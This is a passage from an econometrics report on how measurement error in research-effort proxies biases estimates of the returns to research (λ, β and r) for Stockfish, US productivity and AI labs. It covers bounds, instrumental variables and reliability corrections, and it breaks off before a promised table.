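The range is narrow when the two series are highly correlated. On a balanced growth path, the slope from regressing $\log A$ on log effort is $r$. The correlation of 0.974 in the US productivity data gives an $R^2$ of 0.949, so the upper end is about 5 percent above the lower. If both series grew at roughly steady rates, $r$ would lie between about 0.267 and 0.281. These figures and the numerical bounds below are this report's own approximations.

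Random errors in individual years therefore can't have changed this slope by much. But the range doesn't account for a proxy with the wrong trend. Suppose the log of measured effort rises 20 percent faster than the log of true effort throughout the period. Multiplying a variable by 1.2 doesn't change its correlation with anything, so $R^2$ is still 0.949 and the range is just as narrow. The true $r$ would lie between 0.320 and 0.337, entirely outside the range.

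A high $R^2$ does not rule out a wrong trend in the proxy, because a wrong trend can change the slope of the line while leaving the points close to it. This kind of error is also correlated with true effort, which violates the classical assumptions. The mistake could be serious near the threshold of 1. With the same 20 percent error in the proxy, an estimated range of 0.95 to 1.00, which would seem to rule out acceleration, would correspond to a true range of 1.14 to 1.20.

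### Wide bounds on λ, tighter bounds on r

The Jones law regression also includes $\log A$. If $A$ contains no error, the same argument applies after partialling it out:

$$\hat\lambda \le \lambda \le \frac{\hat\lambda}{R_p^2}$$

The partial $R^2$, written $R_p^2$, is the share the proxy explains of the variation in log growth that $\log A$ leaves unexplained. It is also the lowest possible value of the conditional reliability $m$. Erickson says researchers rarely use these bounds because they are often too wide. In his example, a partial correlation of 0.1 allows any slope between 0.1 and 10.

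The Stockfish data have this problem. Erdil and colleagues don't give a partial $R^2$, but their p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a test statistic of about 2.9. In an ordinary regression with 255 observations and three coefficients, that implies

$$R_p^2 = \frac{2.88^2}{2.88^2+252} \approx 0.032$$

$\lambda$ could therefore be anywhere between 0.39 and 12.3, a roughly 30-fold range. The published standard error suggests a stronger relationship. Dividing the estimate of 0.392 by its standard error of 0.079 gives a statistic of 5.0, which corresponds to a partial $R^2$ of about 0.09 and an upper end of 4.4. The two conversions probably disagree because neither formula is exact for the model the study fitted, a maximum-likelihood model with sudden jumps.

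A $\lambda$ of 12.3 is not believable, although the classical assumptions do not exclude it. That value would mean that running 10 percent more tests more than triples the rate of progress, and that errors in the test counts explain every departure from the Jones law, including the 2020 jump.

The bounds on $r$ are much tighter because $\beta$ rises along with $\lambda$. Erickson gives a general formula for the coefficient on an accurately measured variable, given the coefficient on the mismeasured one. Applied to the Jones law, it becomes

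$$\beta = \hat\beta + \gamma(\lambda-\hat\lambda)$$

which is the relationship behind the earlier identity for $r$. With Stockfish's input slope $\gamma$ of about 0.42, each increase of 1 in $\lambda$ adds 0.42 to $\beta$. At the upper end, $\beta$ is about 5.45 and $r$ is about 2.3, just below the growth ratio of 2.4 that the identity sets as a ceiling. So $r$ lies between 0.83 and 2.3, and this range still contains 1.

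The data barely constrain how fast any acceleration would be. The difference $\lambda-\beta$, which sets the speed, could be anywhere from −0.08 to 6.9. Progress would gradually slow at the lower end, while at the upper end, with initial growth of 0.55 per year, $A$ would become infinite in about three months.

For US productivity, the same calculation gives a partial $R^2$ of about 0.035 and a $\lambda$ between 1.3 and 38. Even so, the identity keeps $r$ between 0.245 and 0.273.

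### When efficiency is mismeasured too

These bounds assume an accurate record of software efficiency. Klepper and Leamer (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, dropped that assumption but required the errors to be unrelated to each other and to the true values of the explanatory variables.

Their method uses each variable as the outcome in turn. For the Jones law, the analyst runs three regressions and rearranges them into the same form to get three pairs of values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If each coefficient has the same sign in all three, the true pair lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three pairs. With more variables, the triangle becomes the smallest convex shape that contains all the estimates. If the signs differ, the data place no limit on the coefficients.

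The table uses the earlier invented case with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a conditional reliability of 0.5. The other assumed values are a variance of 1 for $\log A$, a variance of 0.25 for the proxy after partialling out $\log A$, and a partial $R^2$ of 0.25.

| Outcome variable | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log growth of A | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.91 |
| Proxy for effort | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
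| Log A | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

All the estimates are positive, so the triangle contains the true pair. Since $\beta$ is positive everywhere inside it, $r$ must lie between the smallest and largest ratios at the corners, 0.91 and 1.54, a range that includes the true value of 1.25. An analyst who knew that $A$ was accurate could use the line between the first two corners instead of the whole triangle. In this example, that would narrow the possible pairs but not the range for $r$.

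The two estimates of $\beta$ can differ in sign when progress is speeding up, because a very noisy proxy can then make the ordinary estimate negative. The reverse regression overstates $\lambda$, and with it $\beta$, so it gives a positive value. If the signs differ and $A$ might also contain errors, the coefficients have no finite bounds. The errors could be so large that true effort and true efficiency were perfectly correlated, in which case no regression could separate their effects. Frisch warned that regressions on such data still produce definite-looking coefficients, each of which is one observation error divided by another.

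The Jones law doesn't quite meet the conditions of this theorem, because an error in the starting value of $A$ affects two of the three variables at once. *Consistent sets of estimates for regressions with correlated or uncorrelated measurement errors* (Bekker, Kapteyn and Wansbeek, 1985) derives bounds for correlated errors like these. The analyst has to state the largest plausible variances and covariances of the errors, and the possible coefficients then fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. For Stockfish, the analyst would have to judge how accurate the Elo ratings are, and the published estimates don't include that judgment.

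### What a minimum reliability adds

Outside knowledge about the size of the errors can restore finite bounds or tighten existing ones. According to Bekker and colleagues, Leamer and Klepper use what an analyst may know about how large the errors could be, or about how high $R^2$ could rise if all the explanatory variables were accurate.

When effort is the only mismeasured variable, both kinds set a minimum for the conditional reliability $m$. If $m$ is at least $m_0$, the upper bound on $\lambda$ falls to $\hat\lambda/m_0$. If perfect data on effort would explain at most a share $c$ of the remaining variation in growth, $m$ must be at least $R_p^2/c$. A limit on $\lambda$ itself works the same way. The table applies these limits to Stockfish, where the lowest possible $r$ is 0.83 in every row.

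| What the analyst assumes | Lowest m | Highest λ | Highest β | Highest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the classical error model | 0.03 | 12.3 | 5.45 | 2.3 |
| Perfect effort data would explain at most 10% of the remaining variation | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| λ is at most 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| m is at least 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.0 |

The 10 percent limit in the second row is a guess, but it seems reasonable because luck probably accounts for most of the variation in a chess engine's progress from one fortnight to the next. The limit of 1 on $\lambda$ is the one Tadepalli uses. Either assumption removes the absurd values of $\lambda$ and greatly narrows the range for $r$, which still includes 1 in both cases. Only the last row excludes acceleration, and it requires direct evidence about the quality of the test counts.

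A minimum for the overall reliability $\kappa$ is easier to think about, but it can be a weak constraint. In a study of household incomes, Bekker and colleagues capped the standard deviation of each variable's error at between 15 and 40 percent of the variable's own standard deviation. Those limits correspond to minimum reliabilities of about 0.98 and 0.84. In the US productivity data, a minimum of 0.84 would add nothing, because the correlation with productivity already implies a $\kappa$ of at least 0.949. A minimum of 0.98 would raise the lowest $m$ to 0.61 and cut the highest $\lambda$ from 38 to 2.2.

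Assumptions about reliability can also conflict with assumptions about the coefficients. Klepper and Stapleton (1987), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Restricted Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, point out that if the limits on error are tight enough, no coefficient values will satisfy a false restriction, so the restriction can be tested. For Stockfish, a minimum $m$ of 0.5 would put $\lambda$ at 0.78 or less. Apart from sampling error, assuming the test counts are that reliable is therefore incompatible with setting $\lambda$ to 1, as Bloom and colleagues do for the US economy.

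### When the true value falls outside the bounds

The bounds can fail if the proxy's error is correlated with the regression's error term. Suppose a lucky breakthrough leads chess developers to run many easy follow-up tests. The test counts then exaggerate effort just when growth is unusually fast. Frisch showed that without his assumptions about the errors, the true slope could take any value.

Erickson found that, for a positive estimated slope, a negative correlation between the two errors leaves the bounds intact, while a positive correlation widens them. The bounds disappear if that correlation could be as large as the partial correlation between the proxy and growth. For Stockfish, the p-value implies a partial correlation of only about 0.18, so if the correlation between the errors could be that large, the data would no longer limit $\lambda$ at all.

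AI data could easily have errors of this kind, for example when an analyst uses training compute to measure both effort and software efficiency.

The bounds can also fail if true effort responds to the prospects for progress, as it may for Stockfish. If developers work more when they expect fast progress, the ordinary regression attributes to effort some growth that would have happened anyway. This upward bias can outweigh the attenuation, so $\lambda$ may be below 0.39 and $r$ below 0.83. The upper bounds remain valid because the same response also raises the reverse estimate. If developers instead work harder when progress stalls, the lower bounds remain valid, but the true values may exceed the upper bounds.

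Panel data have a similar difficulty. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) sets bounds on the size of an effect by comparing an estimate from changes within each unit with one from the pooled data. The pooled estimate is an upper limit only if omitted variables push it away from zero. The paper recommends a one-sided bound instead if reverse causation could pull the pooled estimate toward zero.

The range from 0.83 to 2.3 for Stockfish isn't a confidence interval. It reflects an identification problem, which would remain however large the sample was. The ends of the range are also subject to sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Manski (2026) distinguishes the two problems in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

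Allowing for two standard errors would lower the bottom of that range to about 0.53. The top would hardly move, because even a partial $R^2$ of zero would only raise it to the growth ratio of 2.4. The upper bound on $\lambda$ is much less stable, since a partial $R^2$ near zero would make it very large. In the few US bootstrap samples with a negative $\lambda$, the bounds would have the wrong sign.

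Narrowing these ranges requires a better measure of effort or more information about the errors in the existing one.

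## Using a second noisy measure as an instrument

A second measure of research effort can help even if it is as noisy as the first. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, only true effort makes them move together, so an analyst can use their covariance to estimate how much of the variation comes from true effort. The analyst can also use one measure as an instrument for the other. In a large sample, this recovers $\lambda$ rather than a range that contains it. The derivations and numerical examples in this section are original unless a source is cited.

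### How an instrument works

An instrument is a variable that moves with the mismeasured variable but is unrelated to the errors in the equation. Suppose a lottery gives extra money to half of a large number of research groups. The winners' measured log effort averages 0.4 higher than the losers', and their log growth averages 0.2 higher. The figures for individual groups may be inaccurate, but the lottery is unrelated to the errors, so they have the same average in both halves. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives an elasticity of 0.5, without attenuation.

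The general formula follows from putting the proxy into the simple model in place of true effort:

$$y = a + \lambda x^* + (e - \lambda u)$$

The proxy $x^*$ is correlated with the term in brackets because both contain $u$, and this correlation causes the attenuation. If an instrument $z$ is uncorrelated with that term, then $\text{cov}(z,y) = \lambda\,\text{cov}(z,x^*)$, and therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{cov}(z,y)}{\text{cov}(z,x^*)}$$

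Burlig points out in *Program Evaluation Lecture 09* that an analyst can test only one of the two conditions, that the instrument is correlated with the proxy. The analyst can't test whether the instrument is unrelated to the errors, because nobody observes them.

### Two proxies for the same effort

Let the first proxy be $x_1 = x + u_1$ and the second $x_2 = s x + u_2$, leaving out constants. The scale $s$ allows the second proxy to rise by more or less than true effort does. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unrelated to each other, to true effort and to the regression's own error, then

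$$\frac{\text{cov}(x_2,y)}{\text{cov}(x_2,x_1)} = \frac{s\lambda\,\text{var}(x)}{s\,\text{var}(x)} = \lambda$$

The table adds a second proxy to the earlier four-year example, in which the true elasticity is 0.5. The new proxy has errors of its own and rises only half as much as true effort, but its scale cancels out of the estimate when it is used as an instrument.

| Year | True log effort | First proxy | Second proxy | Log growth of A |
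|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |

Regressing log growth on the first proxy gives 0.4, and regressing it on the second gives 0.8, but both estimates are wrong. Using the second proxy as an instrument for the first gives the correct value, 0.5, which is the second proxy's covariance with log growth (1) divided by its covariance with the first proxy (2).

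For the Jones law, the analyst first partials out $\log A$ from log growth and from both proxies, then takes the same ratio of the residuals:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{cov}(\tilde x_2,\tilde y)}{\text{cov}(\tilde x_2,\tilde x_1)}$$

The tildes mark residuals. This step leaves errors that are unrelated to $\log A$ unchanged, so the ratio still approaches $\lambda$. The estimate of $\beta$ is also correct, because $\hat\beta - \gamma\hat\lambda$ doesn't depend on the noise. In the earlier case, with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a conditional reliability of 0.5, ordinary regression gives an $r$ of 0.91, while the instrument gives the true value of 1.25.

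The choice of instrument matters because only the proxy in the regression has to have the right scale. The instrument can have the wrong scale and even the wrong trend, since partialling out $\log A$ removes the part of it that moves with $\log A$. If the regression proxy rises by $\pi$ percent for every 1 percent rise in true effort, the estimate of $\lambda$ approaches $\lambda/\pi$ while $\hat\beta$ stays correct, so the estimate of $r$ approaches $r/\pi$. With $\pi = 1.2$, a true $r$ of 1.25 would appear as 1.04. An upward drift in the regression proxy would also lower the estimate of $r$, as in an ordinary regression.

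US data suggest that this problem is large. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk report two measures of research labour for 1968 to 2019 in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (2023). The number of researchers grew by 2.10 percent a year, while research spending divided by researchers' wages grew by 2.45 percent, which is 17 percent faster. The broader measure that Erdil and colleagues used grew by 5.15 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, more than twice as fast as either. Instrumenting one of these series with another would correct for the random errors, but the analyst would still have to decide which growth rate is right.

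### Twins, students and repeated answers

Labour economists have used repeated measures for decades, because two people can report the same fact. *Estimates of the Economic Return to Schooling from a New Sample of Twins* (Ashenfelter and Krueger, 1994) compares the wages of identical twins with different amounts of schooling. The comparison holds genes fixed, but twins usually have similar schooling, so reporting errors make up a large part of the measured differences, as they can in measured changes in research effort from year to year.

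Their survey therefore asked each twin about both twins' schooling, which gave two measures of the difference in schooling within each pair. After correcting for measurement error, they found that another year of schooling raised wages by 12 to 16 percent. This was higher than earlier estimates, as attenuation would predict. When Rouse added three more years of the same survey, the return fell to about 10 percent, so chance may have inflated the first figure.

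The method would fail if twins tended to make the same mistakes. *Measurement Error in Schooling* compares several models of the errors in data on identical twins and on other siblings. Versions of the classical model fit both datasets about as well as more flexible ones.

With two equally good measures, there's no reason to prefer one as the instrument. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, use both directions. Their data come from repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, with payments that depended on the answers. In effect, the analyst enters every observation twice, swapping the roles of the two measures, and estimates a single slope:

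$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{cov}(x_1,y)+\text{cov}(x_2,y)}{2\,\text{cov}(x_1,x_2)}$$

The standard errors have to allow for each observation being entered twice, because the duplicates add no new data. Gillen and colleagues replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error.

This works only if both measures have the same scale. In the four-year example, instrumenting the first proxy with the second gives 0.5 and the reverse gives 1.0, because the second proxy moves only half as much as true effort. Combining the two estimates gives 0.75. The method would suit two counts of the same researchers better than a headcount paired with a count of papers.

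### When the two errors overlap

Measures of research effort probably share some of their errors. Suppose that after partialling out $\log A$, true effort has a variance of 1, each proxy's error has a variance of 0.5, and the two errors have a covariance of 0.2. Ignoring any covariance between true effort and the errors, noise then makes up a third of each proxy's variance. This share is realistic, since *Measuring Measurement Error* (Pancost and Schaller, 2021) estimates that noise makes up over 30 percent of the variation in the average explanatory variable, based on 2,552 instrumental-variable regressions from 323 economics and finance papers.

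Ordinary regression recovers $1/(1+0.5)$ of $\lambda$, or 67 percent. The instrument recovers $1/(1+0.2)$, or 83 percent, so it removes half of the bias. The table shows the estimate of $r$ for different error covariances, using the same exponents as before and a true $r$ of 1.25.

| Covariance of the two errors | Share of λ recovered | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 125% | 1.35 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.25 |
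| 0.2 | 83% | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 71% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 (identical errors) | 67% | 1.05 |

If the two proxies have identical errors, the second adds no information and the estimate is the same as in ordinary regression. If their errors are negatively correlated, the estimate is too high. Regressing on the average of the two proxies would recover 74 percent of $\lambda$ if the errors have a covariance of 0.2, and 80 percent if they are independent.

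A high correlation between the proxies doesn't by itself show that their errors are independent, because shared errors also raise it. In the example, the correlation after partialling out $\log A$ is 0.67 if the errors are independent and 0.80 if they have a covariance of 0.2. Without partialling out $\log A$, a common trend could push the correlation close to 1 in both cases.

With a third measure, the analyst can partly check the instruments by instrumenting the first proxy with each of the other two. The two estimates should agree apart from sampling error. Snell (2025) develops a sequence of tests of this general kind for regressions with a mismeasured explanatory variable, and combines the instruments only if none of the tests rejects them. In applications to wages over the business cycle and to unemployment and burglary in US states, correcting for measurement error raised the estimates.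 But if all three measures of research effort included the same sales staff, the two estimates could agree and still be wrong.

### Candidate pairs for AI research

None of the published estimates of $r$ discussed so far uses one measure of effort as an instrument for another. The table lists some pairs an analyst could try.

| Measures | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Total staff and payroll divided by the average wage | Both include people who don't do research |
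| Total staff and job postings | Postings track hiring, and both rise when a company expands its sales team |
| Total staff and paper authors | Successful research produces more papers |
| Total staff and compute purchases | They measure different inputs, and both may follow funding rounds |
| Research compute and training compute | Outsiders often derive one from the other |

Sometimes the second measure adds no information to the first. In the four-lab panel from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, dividing staff costs by the average wage returns the original headcount, including its errors, wherever the wage comes from company accounts. Using research compute as an instrument for training compute would also give the same estimate as the ordinary regression, because the panel fixes the ratio between them.

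The errors in staff and compute purchases are more independent, but the two measure different inputs. Suppose true effort is two-thirds compute and one-third staff by weight, and that after partialling out $\log A$, both have the same variance and their correlation is 0.5. A regression on staff alone would recover 67 percent of $\lambda$. Using compute as an instrument for staff would give an estimate of 167 percent of $\lambda$, because compute affects progress directly as well as through its correlation with staff.

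Counts of staff and paper authors may be the best pair of measures available to outsiders, since commercial databases and publication records go wrong for different reasons. But papers are partly an output of research, so a lucky discovery that speeds up progress also leads to more papers, which may bring in more authors. Suppose luck that raises log growth by 1 also raises the log author count by 0.1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, true effort has a variance of 1 and effort explains 10 percent of the remaining variation in growth, then using the author count as the instrument gives an estimate of 0.73 for $\lambda$.

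Reversing the roles, with authors in the regression and staff as the instrument, avoids this bias because the luck in the author count is unrelated to staff numbers. But the scale of the estimate then depends on the author count, so $r$ will be too low if that count grows faster than research effort. Combining the estimates from both directions would bring back part of the bias from luck.

Patents raise the same problem. Growiec and colleagues treat patent applications as the output of research, while Erdil and colleagues note that other studies use patents as an input. They add that a change in patent law can change the number of patents even if research stays the same, which would lead to a very low estimate of $\lambda$.

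Commercial secrecy could make the two measures err in opposite directions. When an AI company starts selling products, its total staff may grow faster than its research team while its researchers publish less. The staff count would then overstate research effort and the author count would understate it, so using one as an instrument for the other would make the estimate of $\lambda$ too high.

The companies could construct a much better pair of measures from payroll records for research teams and an independent count of people who contribute to research code. The two would measure nearly the same group, and their errors would come from different sources.

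### Instruments from the same series

An analyst with only one proxy can use last year's value as an instrument for this year's. This works if true effort persists from year to year and the errors don't. With a signal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the share of $\lambda$ recovered is

$$\frac{\rho_x}{\rho_x + 0.5\rho_u}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_u$ are the correlations between consecutive years for true effort and for the error, after partialling out $\log A$. If $\rho_x$ is 0.6 and the errors are independent from year to year, the method recovers all of $\lambda$. If $\rho_u$ is also 0.6, it recovers 67 percent, the same as ordinary regression. With a $\rho_u$ of 0.9, it recovers only 57 percent.

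Lagged values therefore work better as instruments for publication counts whose errors depend on conference dates than for headcounts that miss the same companies every year. They are also valid only if last year's effort has no direct effect on this year's growth, which would not hold if research took two years to produce better software.

The economist Arthur Lewbel found another way to do without a second measure in *Constructing Instruments for Regressions with Measurement Error When No Additional Data Are Available* (1997). He built instruments from products and squares of the variables already in the regression, and applied the method to patents and R&D spending. One such instrument is the proxy multiplied by the outcome, with both measured from their means. In the simple model, this gives

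$$\lambda = \frac{\text{mean of } x^* y^2}{\text{mean of } (x^*)^2 y}$$

For example, suppose true log effort is −1, −1 or 2, each equally likely, and the proxy is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. Log growth is half of true log effort. The numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 1, so the ratio gives the true elasticity of 0.5, while ordinary regression gives 0.33.

This instrument requires true effort to have a skewed distribution, such as one with many values slightly below the mean and a few far above it. If the distribution is symmetric, both averages are zero and the ratio is meaningless. The errors must also be independent of true effort and of each other, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.

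AI data may not have enough skew. The logarithm of steadily growing effort is symmetric around its midpoint, and partialling out $\log A$ removes most of the trend anyway. Skewness is also hard to measure in small samples. With the four-lab panel's 27 observations, a skewness estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so moderate skew would be hard to distinguish from none. Stockfish has more data, but squaring the outcome would give a few extreme observations, such as the 2020 jump, a lot of influence.

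### Weak instruments and short series

A valid instrument can still be useless in practice. The estimate has the covariance of the two proxies in its denominator, so if that covariance is close to zero, sampling error can make the estimate much too high or much too low. Dong and Millimet note that instrumental-variable estimates are also biased, although they converge to the true value as the sample grows.

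Econometricians usually check for this with an F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts the proxy with the other variables held fixed. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument is weak if its F-statistic is below 10. Two proxies with independent errors and a conditional reliability of 0.67 each would reach 10 with about 16 annual observations. In the earlier eight-year series, conditional reliability was about 0.23, and two proxies with that reliability would need about 180 years of data.

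The US productivity series is long enough for a second measure of effort to be a strong instrument. If the existing measure has a conditional reliability of 0.61 and the second were equally good, the F-statistic would be about 37. But the instrument would not strengthen the weak evidence that research effort has an effect. It would raise the estimate of $\lambda$ from 1.33 to about 2.2 and the standard error from 0.82 to about 1.3, leaving their ratio unchanged. Erdil and colleagues also think an instrument is unlikely to help with the US data, because instruments typically reduce bias but add noise.

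The closest application to AI labs is in the appendix of Whitfill and Wu's paper on compute bottlenecks, which uses an instrument to estimate how easily compute and labour replace each other, rather than $\lambda$ or $r$. The explanatory variable is the wage at each lab relative to the price of compute, and the instrument is the local wage for skilled labour. The instrument is meant to remove the influence of rising researcher productivity, which could raise both wages and the use of compute.

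| Model | Ordinary estimate | Instrumental estimate | Standard error | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a simple quantity | 2.58 | 2.77 | 0.31 | 124.9 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 9.9 |

Local wages should also be unrelated to random errors in the compute prices and headcounts, so the instrument could correct for those errors too. Using it raises the first estimate by only 7 percent, less than one standard error. Either these errors cause little bias or 27 observations are too few to detect it.

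The second model also controls for training compute, which reduces the F-statistic by more than 90 percent. Anyone estimating $r$ from such data would see a similar drop, because $\log A$ also has a strong trend.

### When effort follows expected progress

A second noisy measure can't correct for effort that responds to the prospects for progress, as it may have done for Stockfish. Both proxies measure true effort, so any link between true effort and the regression's own error affects both of them. Write $\tilde x$ for the part of true log effort that is unrelated to $\log A$. With independent measurement errors, the two methods approach

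$$\text{ordinary regression: } m\left(\lambda + \frac{\text{cov}(\tilde x,e)}{\text{var}(\tilde x)}\right), \qquad \text{instrument: } \lambda + \frac{\text{cov}(\tilde x,e)}{\text{var}(\tilde x)}$$

The instrument removes $m$ but leaves the full bias from researchers' response to good prospects. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4, this bias adds 0.2, and $m$ is 0.67. Ordinary regression gives 0.4, which is correct only because the two biases cancel, while the instrument gives 0.6. A higher estimate from an instrument therefore doesn't prove that the ordinary estimate was too low.

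The twins study attracted the same criticism. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) points out that if twins differ in ability, correcting for reporting error magnifies the bias from ability. In *Double Trouble*, Bound and Solon (1998) cite evidence of such differences. Differences in twins' birth weight are correlated with differences in both their schooling and their IQ. Bound and Solon still think the twins data can help to tighten an upper bound on the return to schooling, if ability biases estimates of that return upward.

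The same reasoning could help with Stockfish. If developers work harder when they expect fast progress, a repeated-measure estimate would be an upper bound on $\lambda$, probably far below the 12.3 from the reverse regression. With a conditional reliability of 0.73, for example, the estimate would be about 0.54. If developers instead work harder when progress stalls, the estimate would be a lower bound.

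Removing this bias requires an instrument, like the lottery, that changes effort for reasons unrelated to the prospects for research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but found no candidate that both had enough data and rested on an assumption clearly more plausible than that effort doesn't respond to prospects. Electricity prices might be worth trying, since they could affect how much computing time volunteers donate for tests, but the effect may be too small to detect.

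Experiments could create the variation directly. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how easily compute and labour replace each other, and also hope to estimate $\lambda$ and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Randomly assigning researchers or compute to projects would make effort independent of the projects' prospects, and the experimenters would know how much they had assigned. A short trial could estimate $\lambda$, but $\beta$ depends on how progress changes as $A$ rises, which would take much longer to observe.

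## Correcting the estimate with a known reliability

An analyst who knows what share of a proxy's variation is noise can remove the attenuation by arithmetic, without an instrument. That share is hard to find, and an imprecise figure can make the estimate worse. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original.

### Subtracting the noise before solving

When effort is the only explanatory variable, the regression slope approaches $\kappa\lambda$, so dividing it by the reliability $\kappa$ recovers $\lambda$. In the four-year example, 0.4 divided by 0.8 gives the true elasticity of 0.5.

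The Jones law also contains $\log A$, so the right divisor is the conditional reliability $m$, which can be much lower than the overall reliability. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, simulated the effect of blood pressure on a marker of kidney function, with age as a second explanatory variable. When they made blood pressure depend more strongly on age, its overall reliability rose from 0.625 to 0.98, but the regression still recovered only 62.5 percent of the true effect, so dividing by 0.98 would have removed almost none of the bias.

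Wayne Fuller's 1987 textbook covers a more general correction, which works with any number of explanatory variables. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that satisfy

$$\text{cov}(\log A, y) = -\hat\beta\,\text{var}(\log A) + \hat\lambda\,\text{cov}(\log A, x^*)$$

$$\text{cov}(x^*, y) = -\hat\beta\,\text{cov}(\log A, x^*) + \hat\lambda\,\text{var}(x^*)$$

Classical error in the proxy changes only one of these quantities, $\text{var}(x^*)$, which it increases by $\text{var}(u)$. To correct the estimate, the analyst subtracts $\text{var}(u)$ from $\text{var}(x^*)$ and solves the equations again.

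In the earlier invented case with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $\log A$ has a variance of 1, the proxy has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.5. The covariance with log growth is −0.15 for $\log A$ and −0.0125 for the proxy. Solving the equations without a correction gives a $\lambda$ of 0.25 and a $\beta$ of 0.275. Subtracting the error variance of 0.125 from the proxy's variance leaves 0.375, and using that value in the last term gives the true $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Dividing $\hat\lambda$ by the overall reliability of 0.75 would have given only 0.33.

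Subtracting too much for noise can badly distort the corrected $\lambda$ when the proxy and $\log A$ move closely together. In the US productivity data, lowering the assumed reliability $\kappa$ from 0.98 to 0.95 would raise the corrected $\lambda$ from about 2.2 to about 50, and lowering it to 0.94 would make $\lambda$ negative.

The same approach can correct for errors in software efficiency, but the Jones law requires an extra step. An error in the starting value of $A$ also changes measured growth, so the analyst has to subtract the error variance from $\text{var}(\log A)$ and add roughly that variance divided by $G$ to $\text{cov}(\log A, y)$, where $G$ is the typical rise in $\log A$ over an interval.

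### Correcting λ but not β

Both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ need correcting, but a common mistake is to correct only $\lambda$. If the Stockfish test counts have an $m$ of 0.7, dividing 0.392 by 0.7 raises $\lambda$ to 0.56. Noise also lowered the published $\beta$ of 0.476, and its corrected value is about 0.546, so $r$ is about 1.03. Using the published $\beta$ with the corrected $\lambda$ would give an $r$ of 1.18.

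| Case | m | Uncorrected r | Only λ corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.7 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| US productivity | 0.61 | 0.245 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Invented example, steady progress | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Invented example, progress speeding up | 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.25 |

When progress is steady, the uncorrected ratio is already right, and the partial correction doubles it. When progress is speeding up, the partial correction moves $r$ in the wrong direction.

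For Stockfish, the mistake changes the conclusion when $m$ is between about 0.73 and 0.82, because correcting only $\lambda$ puts $r$ above 1, while correcting both exponents leaves it below 1.

### Where a reliability figure can come from

If two proxies have the same scale and independent errors, the analyst can partial out $\log A$ from both and divide their covariance by the variance of one proxy to get that proxy's $m$. Dividing the ordinary slope by $m$ gives the same estimate of $\lambda$ as using that proxy as an instrument for the other, so the correction adds nothing within one dataset. However, the analyst can reuse the error variance in other regressions on the same proxy.

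Nab and Groenwold illustrate the method with real data on pregnant women. Four blood pressure readings per woman, taken half an hour apart, implied a reliability of 0.6 for a single reading. The correction raised the estimated effect of blood pressure on the kidney marker from 1.18 to 2.04. It also widened the 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

In a validation sample, the analyst has both the proxy and the true value for each observation. An AI company might provide one by releasing its actual research staffing for some past years. Regressing true log effort on the proxy and $\log A$ in those years gives $m$ as the coefficient on the proxy. Leaving out $\log A$ would give the wrong value. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers nutrition research, likewise warns that this regression should include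 all the important explanatory variables.

A figure from one company may not apply to another. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, caution that the error variance can differ between the validation data and the main study. Reliability is even less likely to carry over, because it also depends on how much true effort varied. If the errors are equally large, a headcount has a higher overall reliability over ten years of rapid hiring than over three quiet years. It's therefore safer to carry over the error variance and recalculate $m$.

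Without either kind of data, the analyst can assume a range for the error variance. Nab and Groenwold suggest giving it a probability distribution, such as a triangular one with a most likely value and two limits, and repeating the correction for many draws.

For Stockfish, suppose $m$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is most likely 0.8. If the sampling error in $r$ is roughly normal, the probability that $r$ exceeds 1 is about 45 percent, compared with 12 percent if we assume the test counts are perfect. The increase comes from the range assumed for $m$, so someone who thinks the counts are nearly perfect should not accept it.

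### What the correction costs in precision

Dividing the estimate by $m$, which is below 1, enlarges its standard error in the same proportion, and uncertainty about $m$ enlarges it further. The published Stockfish $\lambda$ is 0.392 with a standard error of 0.079, or 20 percent. If $m$ is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.1, or 14 percent, the corrected $\lambda$ is 0.392/0.7 = 0.56. If the two errors are independent, their percentages combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 25 percent, so the corrected $\lambda$ has a standard error of about 0.14.

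This is an improvement only if it reduces the total error from bias and chance combined. The usual measure is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared distance from the truth. The table assumes that the true $\lambda$ is 0.56.

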